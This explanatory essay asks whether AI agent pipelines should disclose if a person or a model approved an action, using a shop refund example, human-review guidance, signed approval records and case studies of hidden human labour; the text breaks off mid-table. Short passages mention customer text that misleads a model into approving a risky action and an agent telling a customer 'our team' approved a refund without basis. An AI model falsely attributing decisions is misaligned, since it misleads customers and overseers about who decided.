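# Should AI agent pipelines disclose whether a person or a model made a decision?

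## Agent pipelines, approvals and what disclosure can mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, such as sending an email, editing a file or moving money. The agent is often part of an agent pipeline, a series of steps in which AI models, ordinary software and sometimes people act or decide and pass the result to the next step. Some actions can cause harm or are hard to undo, so many pipelines hold them until an approver allows or refuses them. The approver may be a person, a second model or a fixed rule, and some products let a company switch between them by changing a setting.

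In agent pipelines, disclosure covers whether anyone records what kind of approver made a decision and who can see that record. A decision-maker label is a record or notice that attributes a decision to a person, a model, a fixed rule or a mixture of these.

### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a $240 coat arrived torn. The shop's support agent, a language model with access to order records, reads the message, looks up the order and compares the complaint with the refund policy. It then proposes running the refund tool for order 7716, for $240. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced a structured text request for other software to run the tool.

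*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint between that request and the tool. Software there assesses each proposed action's value, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the instruction came from the agent's principal or from content the agent retrieved. The checkpoint can allow the action, deny it or send it to a person for review. The system stores the person's decision with the agent's proposal.

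Companies set the threshold for review by risk. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets operations that only read data proceed without review, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter approval for financial transactions. AWS recommends using fixed logic to sort operations by risk. A model that reads the customer's message could be misled by text in it that makes a risky request look harmless.

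The $240 refund goes to review. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, sets out what happens next:

1. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool.
2. It returns the pending items together with a saved state.
3. The developer's own application approves or rejects each item.
4. The same run resumes from the saved state, possibly much later.

The approver decides at step 3, and the pipeline receives only the answer. OpenAI defines human review as a pause in the run so that "a person or policy" can decide. The guide's sample code, which cancels an order, prints "Approval required" and then approves every pending item in a loop without asking anyone. A real application would add a decision at that point, but the run would resume in the same way whether a person or software made it.

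An approval can contain very little information. In LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, an approval is a single field with the value "approve". It doesn't record the approver's name or whether the approver was a person or a model, so a developer who wants either must store it elsewhere. One of the AWS designs has a similar gap, because the approval application holds the credentials and signals success to the workflow engine on the reviewer's behalf. AWS therefore advises companies to record the reviewer's identity and reasons in the application's logs.

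The shop's log might then contain this line:

`14:02:11 refund order=7716 amount=240 status=approved`

The approval could have happened in at least three ways. Dana, a clerk on the refunds desk, may have looked at a photograph of the torn seam and clicked a button. A second model may have compared the proposal with the policy and returned "approve". Or a rule may have fired because the amount was under $300 and the customer had claimed no other refund that year. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example for users of its workflow software, the action likewise runs if either the program approved it automatically as low-risk or a person approved it.

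Finally the agent writes to the customer, "Our team has reviewed your request and approved your refund." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish the plan an agent states, the log of executed tool calls, which the surrounding software writes, and the report the agent writes afterwards. The customer sees only the report, which is this message. If the approval came back as just the word "approve", the agent had no basis for writing "our team".

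### Who decided, and who appears to have decided

The refund can be correct even if the shop's message is wrong about who approved it. There are four possible cases, because the real approver and the one given in the message can each be a person or a model.

| | The message credits a person | The message credits a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decided** | Dana approves, and the customer reads that a clerk approved | Dana approves, and the customer reads that an automatic system approved |
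| **A model decided** | A model approves, and the customer reads that a clerk approved | A model approves, and the customer reads that an automatic system approved |

When the shop presents Dana's work as a machine's output, it engages in hidden human labour, in which people do work inside a service that its users believe is automated. The reverse can also happen, and a model can be presented as a person without anyone intending to deceive. LangChain lets an approver edit an action as well as approve it, for instance by cutting the refund to $120. By default, the software then sends the agent the message "a human reviewer replaced this tool call before it ran", which developers can reword or remove. If they connect a model as the reviewer and leave the default message in place, the agent receives a false label and may well repeat it to the customer.

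Fixed rules are hard to classify in the table. The customer sees a refund issued by a rule as a machine's decision, but a manager chose the $300 limit, so one could fairly call it the manager's decision. *Auditable Agents* (2026) observes that runtime systems often record what executed an action more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it. The shop's log could correctly identify the rule and still leave out the manager.

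Mixed decisions are harder still. Suppose a model recommends the refund and Dana accepts. She may have opened the photograph and read the order history, or she may have clicked through forty recommendations in two minutes. The label "person" is literally true in both cases. The hurried approval is a nominal sign-off, meaning an approval under the name of a person who has not examined the matter. AWS warns that reviewers start rubber-stamping when a company sends them every action, and that review becomes a formality when they see the proposed action without the reasoning, data and likely consequences.

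A person's judgement can also come long before the action. AWS describes standing grants, under which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matching actions run without a fresh request. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for recording approvals in which a decision may come from a fresh human judgement, an automation rule or the reuse of an earlier decision. A decision can be reused only if the policy version is the same, the new context matches the old one under a strict comparison, and the earlier reviewer's credentials still suffice. Each reuse creates a new record that points back to the original human decision or declared rule. An auditor could then see, for example, that Dana approved an equivalent refund in March but never saw this one.

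An informative label for a mixed decision would need more than one word, because it would have to show who proposed the action, who reviewed it, what information the reviewer had and who made the final decision.

### The kind of decision-maker and the individual

A record can hold both the kind of actor that approved something ("a person") and the particular individual ("Dana on the refunds desk"), and reveal them separately. In the sample record of *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), the event type is "human_approval" and the actor is "human-analyst-01", so a reader learns that a person gave the approval but sees only an identifier for that person. The same distinction applies to models. "A model" is the kind, and the particulars are the model's name and version and the company that configured it.

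A customer who wonders whether anybody looked at the photograph only needs to know whether a person or a model made the decision, while an employer investigating a run of bad refunds needs to know which person or model it was. Publishing Dana's name would expose her to angry customers, and she might not be the right person to blame. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of public institutions, Bovens (2007) describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who did what. One remedy is to hold the organisation to account, and another is to judge each individual by their contribution, which Bovens considers morally more adequate than blaming everyone or only the person at the top. The shop could answer to the customer for the refund without naming Dana, as long as it knew what she did.

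### Who learns of it, and in what form

Four audiences have a use for the label. The first is the operator, the company that runs the pipeline, here the shop. When a wrong refund goes out, its staff need to know whether to retrain a clerk, change a model or rewrite a rule. The second is the next reviewer, such as a finance clerk who looks over the day's refunds before the bank pays them and wants to know how much checking has already happened. The third is the person affected, here the customer, who may want to ask for a human review if the refund is refused. The fourth is an auditor or court, which examines the decision later, from outside, and may have reason to doubt the operator's account.

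In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) give a similar list and argue that one record rarely serves everyone on it. A full trace may expose private data, while a short summary may leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend a separate view for each role, all tied to the same action identifier and source record. Saying that a pipeline discloses the approver is therefore incomplete without saying to whom.

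The form of disclosure also matters. The simplest is an internal log kept by the operator. It costs little and helps the shop's engineers, but outsiders depend on the operator's honesty and on how long it keeps its files. With access on request, a customer or auditor can ask for the entry, but they must first know there is something to ask about. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can hold a complete technical trace while the affected person has no notice, no action identifier and no way to get a correction. A notice such as "An automated system approved this refund" informs people without their having to ask. This suits customers, although they cannot check whether the notice is true.

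Signed approval records are meant to make checking possible. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes that the approval entry hold the approver's identity, the prompt the approver saw and the time. In live systems, a cryptographic signature should also bind that identity to the specific action. Such an entry is an approval receipt. The software condenses the details of the refund into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes, and signs it with the approver's secret key. If somebody later changes $240 to $2,400, the signature no longer matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that a log entry like "Alice approved" is inadequate because it does not identify the item, the policy version or the path through the workflow that she approved. In their design, only one component holds the credential for the final action, and it does not issue the payment until it has checked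 the approval record.

It also matters which system records an approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under a user's account, and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery. But the firm's policy also requires a prior grant from a separate authorization server, approved by a signed-in person and tied to the recipient and attachment, and that server's log contains no such grant. If the server's log is complete, the email contradicts the claim as the paper restates it for testing against the policy, but the agent's log alone would not have shown this.

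Zhao and colleagues note that even when all the records agree, none of them can establish what the approver understood. Labels have a further problem, because a signature from Dana's account proves only that someone or something used her key. A script with access to the key would leave the same signature.

### Three outcomes that a label may change

People who argue for disclosure may have different benefits in mind. One is accountability, which Bovens defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency can give the forum information, but it is not itself accountability because it does not oblige any particular body to examine that information. A customer can learn from a notice on the shop's website that a model approves refunds, but accountability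 also requires somebody with standing to ask why a particular refund failed and an organisation that has to answer.

Calibrated trust is a property of the person relying on a decision. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person, so the definition covers both Dana and the model. Trust that matches the agent's real capability is calibrated, trust that exceeds it is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

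Trust is an attitude, so researchers often study what people do with a decision instead. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives two rates for this: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the corresponding failures over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

Both rates are necessary, as an invented example shows. Suppose the finance clerk receives 100 approved refunds, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. Without a label, the clerk passes 81 of the correct ones and stops 4 of the wrong ones. With the label "approved by a person", the clerk passes 88 and stops 2. The clerk now relies more on the earlier approval and makes fewer mistakes overall, 10 instead of 15, but lets through 8 wrong refunds instead of 6. Whether the label helped depends on how much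 worse a wrong payment is than a needless delay. If the label made the clerk better at telling correct refunds from wrong ones, the clerk would pass more of the correct ones and also stop more of the wrong ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong suggestion without verifying it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. The finance clerk makes the first kind of error by paying a fraudulent claim that the model recommended, and the second by missing a duplicate that the model did not flag. The EU's AI Act also uses the term, for a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*).

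Oversight quality is how well the approver, whether a person or a model, stops bad actions and lets good ones through. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive four conditions for human approvers from the aim of reducing risk. Dana needs causal power, meaning that her refusal stops the payment. She needs epistemic access, which here includes the photograph and the order history. She needs self-control, which exhaustion or a long, dull queue can take away. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent bad refunds and not merely to empty the queue.

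A label can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. If the shop attaches Dana's name to every approval, her manager can hold her accountable, but her oversight doesn't improve if the screen never shows her the photograph. If the shop tells customers that a person reviewed the claim, their trust may rise whether or not she examined anything. If it records "model" in a log that only auditors can open, a court could later establish what happened, but the customer's trust wouldn't change because the customer never sees the entry.

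## The design argument for interchangeable approvers

The case for not disclosing whether a person or a model gave an approval comes from software design. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations in alphabetical order. In one design, each processing step had its own module and all the modules read the stored text directly, so changing how characters were packed into memory meant changing every module. In the other, a single module held the text, and the rest could reach it only by calling functions, such as one that returned a given character of a given word. The same change then affected only the module that held the text.

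Under Parnas's principle of information hiding, the designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and hides each one in a module behind an interface. The interface is the set of calls and answers that other parts of the program may rely on.

The shop is likely to change who approves refunds. It might begin with Dana, bring in a model when claims triple after Christmas, and later send claims above $500 back to a person. If the rest of the pipeline relies only on an interface that takes a proposed action and returns "approve" or "refuse", the shop can do all of this without changing the agent or the payment tool. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which documents a setting for changing the reviewer in its coding agent Codex, describes the change as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

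A common interface also makes testing easier. The shop can take 500 old claims whose correct outcome it now knows, send the same proposals to Dana and to the model, and compare their answers. Or it can send new claims to both for a month, recording the model's answers but acting only on Dana's. If each approver had its own route through the software, the shop could not easily tell whether their answers differed because of their judgement or because they had received different information. The common interface also lets the shop send claims to Dana's queue when the model's supplier has an outage.

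The design has to tolerate delay, since a model may answer in a second and a person the next morning. Response time also partly reveals whether a person or a model answered, which the interface hides, because a person can't examine a photograph in 400 milliseconds.

### People behind a programming interface

Amazon applied this idea to human labour. Its patent *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement*, filed in 2001 and granted in 2007, describes a server that accepts small tasks from a program, such as judging whether two photographs show the same person, and passes them to "nodes". A node can be a person at a computer or a computer system working alone. The program specifies the required cost, security and accuracy (for example, the majority answer or a minimum number of matching answers) and receives a result. It does not need information about which kind of node produced the result.

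The Amazon Mechanical Turk marketplace put people in that position. Irani (2015), in *The cultural work of microwork*, traces it to a problem on Amazon's own retail site, where engineers could not get software to find duplicate product pages and paid people to check them. Employers, whom Amazon calls requesters, post tasks at a set price through a web page or a few lines of code. Workers choose tasks and send back answers. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, introduced the service in 2006 as "human-as-a-service".

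The example of a returned record in AWS's *Assignment*, a page of the service's technical reference, contains identifiers for the worker and the task, a status, timestamps and the answer, but no field for whether the worker is a person or a model. Requesters believe a person answered because Amazon sells the service as a human workforce. If a worker pasted the question into a chatbot, the record would have the same fields.

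Irani studied how this arrangement affected the people on both sides of it. She drew on interviews, industry conferences and four years of involvement, during which she helped run a website for the workers, so she wrote as a sympathetic participant. She found that requesters treated managing people as a computing problem. They measured accuracy by majority vote or by planting questions with known answers, and they filtered out unsatisfactory workers. They could refuse to pay without giving a reason. One large requester told her that reading a worker's email cost more than the work itself.

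Her larger argument is that because workers appeared only as code and spreadsheet rows, requesters who commissioned work from thousands of people could think of themselves as inventors rather than employers. Financial incentives reinforced this view. At an industry panel, an investor explained that the market valued software companies more highly than labour companies, and that he had hoped he was investing in the former.

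An approval interface restricts what the person behind it can communicate. Dana may think that a photograph looks edited but that the policy obliges her to pay anyway. If she can return only "approve" or "refuse", she can't pass on her doubt. The same restriction doesn't matter for a sorting routine, which has no doubts to report.

### Other reasons for silence

Amazon also kept worker profiles sparse to protect workers. Sharon Chiarella, who ran Mechanical Turk, told Irani that this reduced the number of decisions employers had to make and prevented discrimination by race or gender. But employers could still filter workers by country. Irani heard engineers joke that they would block anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket, to catch Indian workers who had misreported their location.

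Approvers may need protection too, but the shop can usually shield Dana from angry customers by withholding her name, while still telling them that a person decided. This isn't enough on a very small team, because if the shop has only one refunds clerk, "a person refused your claim" identifies her to anyone who knows the shop.

An operator may also want to leave off the label because customers are prejudiced against machines. Suppose the model judges torn coats as well as Dana does, but customers contest its refusals twice as often because they dislike being refused by a machine. The label then adds appeals without improving decisions. But the operator must first establish that the model is as good as Dana, since customers are right to distrust a worse approver. The operator also has a financial interest in omitting the label, because it saves money when fewer people appeal.

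Blind evaluation has the strongest case of the three. An assessor who compares Dana's decisions with the model's should not know who made each one, for the same reason that doctors in a drug trial should not know which patients took the placebo. But the blinding is temporary, and someone has to keep a record of who made each decision so that the assessor's scores can later be sorted into Dana's and the model's.

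These are all reasons to withhold something from a particular audience for a particular time, and the company can still keep a complete internal record.

### When hiding costs the recipient nothing

Parnas's modules can stand in for one another because callers rely on a definite specification. A list is either in alphabetical order or it isn't, and anyone can check by reading it. The word "approve" comes with no such guarantee. The finance clerk who receives it has to judge how likely it is to be correct, and the customer has to judge what can be done if it isn't. Hiding the approver is harmless to them only if neither judgement would change on learning who it was. Two equations express this:

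```
P(correct | approved, x, person) = P(correct | approved, x, model)

R(x, person) = R(x, model)
```

Here *x* is everything the recipient can see about the case, such as the amount, the item and the stated reason. P(correct | approved, *x*, person) is the probability that the approval is right, given *x* and that a person issued it. The right-hand side is the same probability for a model. R is the rights and remedies that follow from the decision, including who must explain it, who can reverse it and who pays if it was wrong. Both equations must hold for every *x* the recipient may meet. For a customer facing a refusal, the same equations must hold with "refused" in place of "approved".

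The recipient sees only *x*, which leaves out some facts about the coat and the policy, so whether the refund is right is a matter of probability. If *x* contained every fact, the refund would be right or wrong whoever had approved it, and the first equation would always be true.

When both equations hold, the label has no practical value. The clerk chooses between paying and holding the money, and the customer between accepting and appealing. The best choice depends on how likely the decision is to be right and on which remedies are available. If neither varies with the approver, the best choice doesn't either. But the equations leave out that someone refused a loan may want to know that a person considered the application, even if knowing wouldn't change what they do next.

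### How the condition fails

The first equation fails most simply when the approvers see different things. Dana sees the photograph of the torn seam, while the model receives only the customer's description. The finance clerk sees "torn coat, $240, approved" in both cases, but Dana's approval rules out more false claims. The model's approval could rule out more if it checked the account's whole history and Dana saw only one message. The shop can reduce the difference by giving both the same evidence, although Dana may still remember that the customer returned a torn coat last month.

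Different errors are harder to notice, because equal averages can conceal them. Suppose that each approver has approved 1,000 refunds, and that a later audit finds these mistakes (the figures are invented):

| Wrong approvals | 900 claims in English | 100 claims in Portuguese | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana** | 18 (2%) | 12 (12%) | 30 (3%) |
| **The model** | 27 (3%) | 3 (3%) | 30 (3%) |

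Each approver is wrong 3% of the time, so someone who knows only that a refund was approved can't use the label to judge whether the approval was right. But the finance clerk can also see what language the claim is in. For a claim in Portuguese, Dana's approval is four times as likely to be wrong, so the clerk should recheck hers first.

Errors can also come in clusters. If the model accepts one forged courier receipt, it will probably accept every copy of it, whereas Dana's mistakes may be largely unrelated. An auditor who finds one bad refund from the model should therefore search for others like it, even if each of the model's approvals is as reliable as each of Dana's. The first equation applies to one case at a time, so it is too weak a test for anyone who handles many.

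Routing causes a less obvious failure. Suppose Dana and the model are equally good at every kind of claim, and each wrongly approves 1% of easy claims and 10% of hard ones. The shop sends hard claims to Dana, which the interface allows. The model approves 900 easy claims, 9 of them wrongly, and Dana approves 100 hard ones, 10 of them wrongly. A finance clerk who cannot see which claims were hard, and has time to recheck 100 refunds, would find on average about 2 of the 19 mistakes by choosing at random, but 10 by choosing the refunds marked "person". A clerk who assumed that human approvals were safer would check the wrong refunds. Marking claims "hard case" would help the clerk just as much, but the operator has to disclose one or the other. The ability to route hard cases to people is one of the main attractions of an interchangeable approver, and that routing is enough to make it informative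 whether a person or a model approved a claim.

The second equation fails when the approvers hold different authority. Dana may be allowed to waive the 30-day limit for a customer whose parcel arrived late, while the model can only apply it. A customer refused by the model could then still ask Dana for a waiver, but a refusal from Dana would already have settled that request. If the law or the shop's own terms give customers a right to human review of automated refusals, a customer won't know to ask for that review without being told that a model refused the claim.

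### Modularity and responsibility

The equations are about a recipient who wants to act on a single decision. Critics of modular design focus more on the people who build and run the system, and whether any of them feels responsible for it.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Most could describe possible harms, but most thought someone else should deal with them. A researcher working on general methods thought they were no more open to abuse than any other machine learning. An engineer who had built a translation demo from existing parts thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead near the end of the chain, whose company built virtual-reality software for defence customers, was glad that programme managers stood between him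 and the users. Widder and Nafus conclude that modularity is a way of thinking as well as a way of organising code, and that it gives engineers a respectable reason to disregard whatever lies outside their own module.

The interviews record what engineers believed about responsibility, so they cannot show that modular systems cause more harm. Widder and Nafus also mention other causes, including profit, and found pressures to take responsibility, such as worry about reputation and awkward questions from friends. Still, the pattern carries over easily to approvals. The agent's developer can point to the approval step as the safeguard, and its supplier can point to the shop's policy.

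In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) reach a similar worry through law and economics. They study systems whose parts belong to different companies, each of which controls only its own service. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one company can see. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps knows whom those companies deal with, and may know nothing further along.

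Suppose the shop rents its support agent from a vendor, and the vendor sends approvals to a review firm that uses contractors by day and a model at night. The shop receives only the word "approved". When a customer asks whether anybody looked at the photograph, the shop cannot say, and the vendor may not know either. The interface has hidden the approver from the organisation that has to answer for the decision, which goes well beyond what Parnas's argument requires. He wanted to keep one module's code from depending on the internal workings of another, and managers can know who or what approved a decision without creating that dependence.

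### A uniform interface with a decision-maker field

This suggests a reply to the critics that keeps the engineering benefits. Every approver can return a record of the same shape, and one of its fields can hold the approver's kind:

```
action:       refund order=7716 amount=240
decision:     approve
decided_by:   model
approver_id:  refund-checker-3
evidence:     message, order history
may_waive:    no
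routed_as:    standard
```

The payment tool reads the first two lines and ignores the rest. Replacing the model with Dana changes the values but not the format, so no other component needs rewriting. The last three lines record the differences in information, authority and routing that made the bare label inadequate. The operator can then decide who sees which fields. It can hide `approver_id` from customers, and it can hide `decided_by` from an assessor until scoring is finished.

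A drawback of adding a field is that other code can come to depend on it. The finance team could add a rule that skips the second check whenever `decided_by` is "person", and the next change of approver would then alter how many refunds are checked twice. But if Dana and the model make different mistakes, the second check should depend on which of them approved the refund, and an explicit rule is easier to find and correct than a clerk's private guess.

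The software that obtained the decision is better placed to fill in the field accurately than the agent, which may see only the answer. If a supplier cannot determine whether the approver was a person or a model, "unknown" is a safer default than "person". In a chain of companies, contracts would have to require each supplier to pass the field on. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it flows between companies as one way to widen the accountability horizon, and they warn that documents describing a single stage reveal little about how the stages connect.

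Widder and Nafus give reason to doubt that a field is enough. The engineers they studied already had forms meant to carry information between teams, and often regarded them as paperwork to hand to a contractor. One remedy they discuss is to strengthen the interfaces between companies by having customers routinely question their suppliers and using contracts to back up the answers. In the refund case, this would mean naming someone at the shop who reads the approval records and can suspend an approver.

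Records at least make it possible to assign responsibility. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention (2025)* attributes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains partly to poor record-keeping, which makes the point of failure hard to trace. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI (2026)* proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. An investigator cannot apply that test to a refund approval without knowing whether Dana or the review firm's model approved the refund.

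The operator also needs the `decided_by` field for its own purposes. Suppose the shop moved most approvals from Dana to the model in April, and an audit in June finds 40 wrong refunds among 2,000. If the log includes `decided_by`, the shop can compare the two approvers on similar claims to see whether the first equation roughly holds and whether the change made refunds more or less accurate. Otherwise it can't tell, and it has no evidence that its approvers were interchangeable.

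## Case studies of people hidden behind automated services

A company can know that a person made a decision and still let its customers believe that software did. Researchers, regulators and reporters have documented this in services ranging from taxi apps to drive-through restaurants. Some of the hidden people approve or refuse an action, as Dana does at the shop, while others label the examples a model learns from or grade its answers after users have read them. A decision-maker label would reveal only the people who approve or refuse actions.

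### An identity check behind a taxi ride

Uber's drivers sometimes have to take a selfie before they can work, and software compares it with the photograph on file. Gray and Suri (2019), in *Ghost Work*, describe what can happen when the two don't match. A driver they call Sam has shaved off his beard, so Uber's software suspends his account and sends the pictures to CrowdFlower, a firm that hands out small paid tasks online. A woman in Hyderabad they call Ayesha has to compare the two thumbnails before a timer runs out. She recognises the eyes and the dimples and clicks "okay". Sam's account works again by the time he reaches his passenger, and neither he nor the passenger knows that Ayesha exists.

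Gray and Suri imagined the scene, but they had spent time with workers like her. They estimate that exchanges like this decided about one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day.

Ayesha does the same job as Dana with much less power. If she had clicked the other button, Sam would have lost work and would probably have blamed face-recognition software. He might have complained that it can't cope with beards, when he needed a second person to look at the photographs. Ayesha also has little protection. Someone else reviews her answer through CrowdFlower's system, and if they reject it, she earns nothing and has no real way to object.

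Gray and Suri, both researchers at Microsoft, studied workers in the United States and India on four platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microsoft's similar internal marketplace. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the research lasted five years and included more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses. The workers were hard to find because the platforms often identify them only by a string of characters. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ghost Work in Modi's India* (2019) reports that the two researchers posted their own paid tasks, then surveyed and visited people who accepted the tasks.

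Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (2019) reports that 30% of people doing such work in a national survey had gone unpaid for some of it. Only 4% of workers on Mechanical Turk earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. Company employees who commissioned the work also ended up bearing costs and risks that the platforms had supposedly removed. Still, between 29% and 54% of workers, depending on the platform, said their main reason for doing the work was something other than money, such as learning skills or being their own boss.

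Gray and Suri count invisibility among the harms of this work, but their figures can't separate its effect from the effects of weak employment law or a surplus of workers. Mechanical Turk is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone would fix the pay, since Amazon has always said that people do the tasks there and the pay was still low.

### Preparing, verifying and impersonating AI

Ayesha took over when software failed. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) places such work in a wider classification of three types. In preparation, people make or label the examples that a model learns from. In verification, they check the output of a system already in use. In impersonation, they do part or all of a job that customers believe software is doing.

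In a study in France in 2017 and 2018, Tubaro and colleagues collected 908 questionnaires from workers on the French platform Foule Factory and invited 72 of them to longer interviews. They also interviewed 14 French workers on international platforms, three workers in Africa who served French clients, and three clients and platform owners. They wanted all these perspectives because workers often don't know what their tasks are for, while companies know but may prefer not to say.

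The workers' accounts of preparation support this. One unemployed woman drew circles around tomatoes in pictures of salads and could not imagine why anyone needed this done. Another worker guessed, probably correctly, that the same task was for a nutrition app.

The clearest account of verification work comes from a transcriber who spent six months checking how well a voice assistant understood French. She listened to short recordings of real users, corrected the software's transcripts and marked noises that might explain its mistakes. The users didn't know she was listening, and she objected strongly to overhearing their private matters. Because she made her corrections after the assistant had responded, a label on its answers saying "software" would have been accurate. Users would have needed a separate notice about who could hear them.

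The evidence for impersonation comes mostly from inside the industry. A student told the researchers about an internship at a start-up that sold personalised luxury travel advice. The company advertised automatic recommendations based on customers' social media, but it sent all the work to people in Madagascar and used no machine learning. A Parisian entrepreneur accused his competitors of similar practices, though he had an obvious interest in doing so. Platform workers could rarely confirm such stories because they seldom saw the finished product.

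At Julie Desk, a French company whose software assistant "Julie" arranged meetings by email, people went from impersonating the software to checking its work. The founders first answered every request themselves for eight months, to learn what the software would have to do. Later, by the company's account, the software handled 80% of the work correctly and people corrected the other 20%. In the terms used for refunds, a model proposed each reply, and a person still had to approve it before it went out. The company described all this on its blog, but people who received an email from Julie had no particular reason to look there.

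Tubaro and colleagues predicted that AI would continue to need all three kinds of work. Their argument about impersonation rests partly on cost, because a company gains from using people only while they are cheaper than the technology. Language models can now write a scheduling email for far less than a person's wage, so that motive is probably weaker for simple written work. Clients may therefore have more reason to worry about people who secretly use AI.

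### Concealment from both sides in Bangladesh

More recent fieldwork suggests that preparation, at least, continues. *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) is based on eight months of fieldwork with online workers in Bangladesh, spread between May 2024 and August 2025. The researchers interviewed 34 workers and other people in the industry, observed almost 60 hours of training classes and wrote short biographies of three participants. Of the 34, 15 labelled data for AI. Many also designed graphics or built websites, so the findings cover online freelancing generally as well as hidden work behind AI.

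Clients made these workers sign non-disclosure agreements, barred them from showing finished projects in their portfolios and sometimes threatened to sue anyone who claimed authorship. This secrecy harms freelancers directly, because they have less to offer the next client if they can't show past work.

Some workers also hid their identities, using borrowed identity documents and software that disguises an internet connection's location to pose as freelancers in the United States. They hoped for better treatment from platforms they considered biased. A client may therefore know that a person did the work but be wrong about who it was. If the client tells its own customers the worker's supposed location, it unknowingly passes on the mistake.

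AWU-CWA, a technology workers' union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, interviewed 15, and found low pay and insecurity similar to those in poorer countries. Both organisations campaign on the subject, and their summary compares conditions in the United States and poorer countries without testing what caused them.

### Why vendors conceal people, and when they reveal them

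*Lifting the curtain* (Newlands, 2021) draws on existing literature and case studies to examine companies that rent out AI over the internet. Newlands finds that vendors regularly hide human work that can happen out of the client's sight, which includes preparing the AI, verifying its output and impersonating it. They become more open when they need the client's help. Suppose a bank rents a chatbot. The vendor may need the bank's staff to supply typical questions and correct the early answers, and it can't ask for that while claiming that the product needs no people. It has to admit some of the product's limits while still promoting it as advanced AI.

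In this example, the client learns about the work its own staff must do without extra pay, but not about the vendor's paid workers. The bank's customers learn about neither. This kind of disclosure depends on whose labour the vendor needs, and the people affected by the chatbot's answers have no say in it.

Newlands identifies several motives for hiding human work, according to *How artificial is artificial intelligence, really?*, an article from her university, BI Norwegian Business School. Hiding the work fits the promise that AI will cut labour costs, helps to raise money and avoids awkward conversations about privacy. It also exposes the vendor to risks such as disappointed customers and trouble with consumer protection agencies, and it deprives the workers of recognition and possibly of better pay.

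Cost is a simpler motive. Solon reported in the *Guardian* article *The Rise of ‘Pseudo-AI’* that some start-ups had found it cheaper and easier to have people act like robots than to build the robots. Tubaro and colleagues collected prices that help explain why. At the time of their study, labelling every pixel of a photograph cost a few dollars, while a simple category label cost one or two cents. A start-up that needed many thousands of precise examples could spend its budget before it had a product.

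### A recruitment tool with undisclosed human scorers

The most detailed source on how concealment affects an actual decision process is *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), which assesses recruitment software that a municipality was considering. It maps the tool and the municipality's own hiring process, showing what information went into each step, what came out and who was responsible. The map is based on the vendor's documents, a live demonstration and interviews. Two of the interviewees had earlier encountered the tool as job candidates at another organisation.

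The tool works in four steps:

1. A candidate answers a series of questions in a chat, which records the answers without judging them.
2. A separate scoring module converts each answer into a standard form and scores it, using either a rule or a language model tuned to that type of question.
3. The tool combines the scores, giving some questions more weight than others, and ranks the candidates.
4. A recruiter sees the ranking and can open each candidate's file to read every question, answer and score.

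For a minority of candidates, the vendor replaced the automatic scoring in step 2 with outsourced human assessors. The vendor explained in its documentation how it chose these candidates, but the recruiter's screen looked the same whether the scoring was human or automatic.

| | Automatic scoring | Human scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **What the scorer considers** | One answer at a time, in standard form | The whole interview |
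| **Influence of earlier answers** | None | They can affect later scores |
| **Vendor's checks for bias** | No detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in the most used models | Not fully covered |
| **What the recruiter sees** | A score for each question and a total | The same, with no sign that a person gave the scores |

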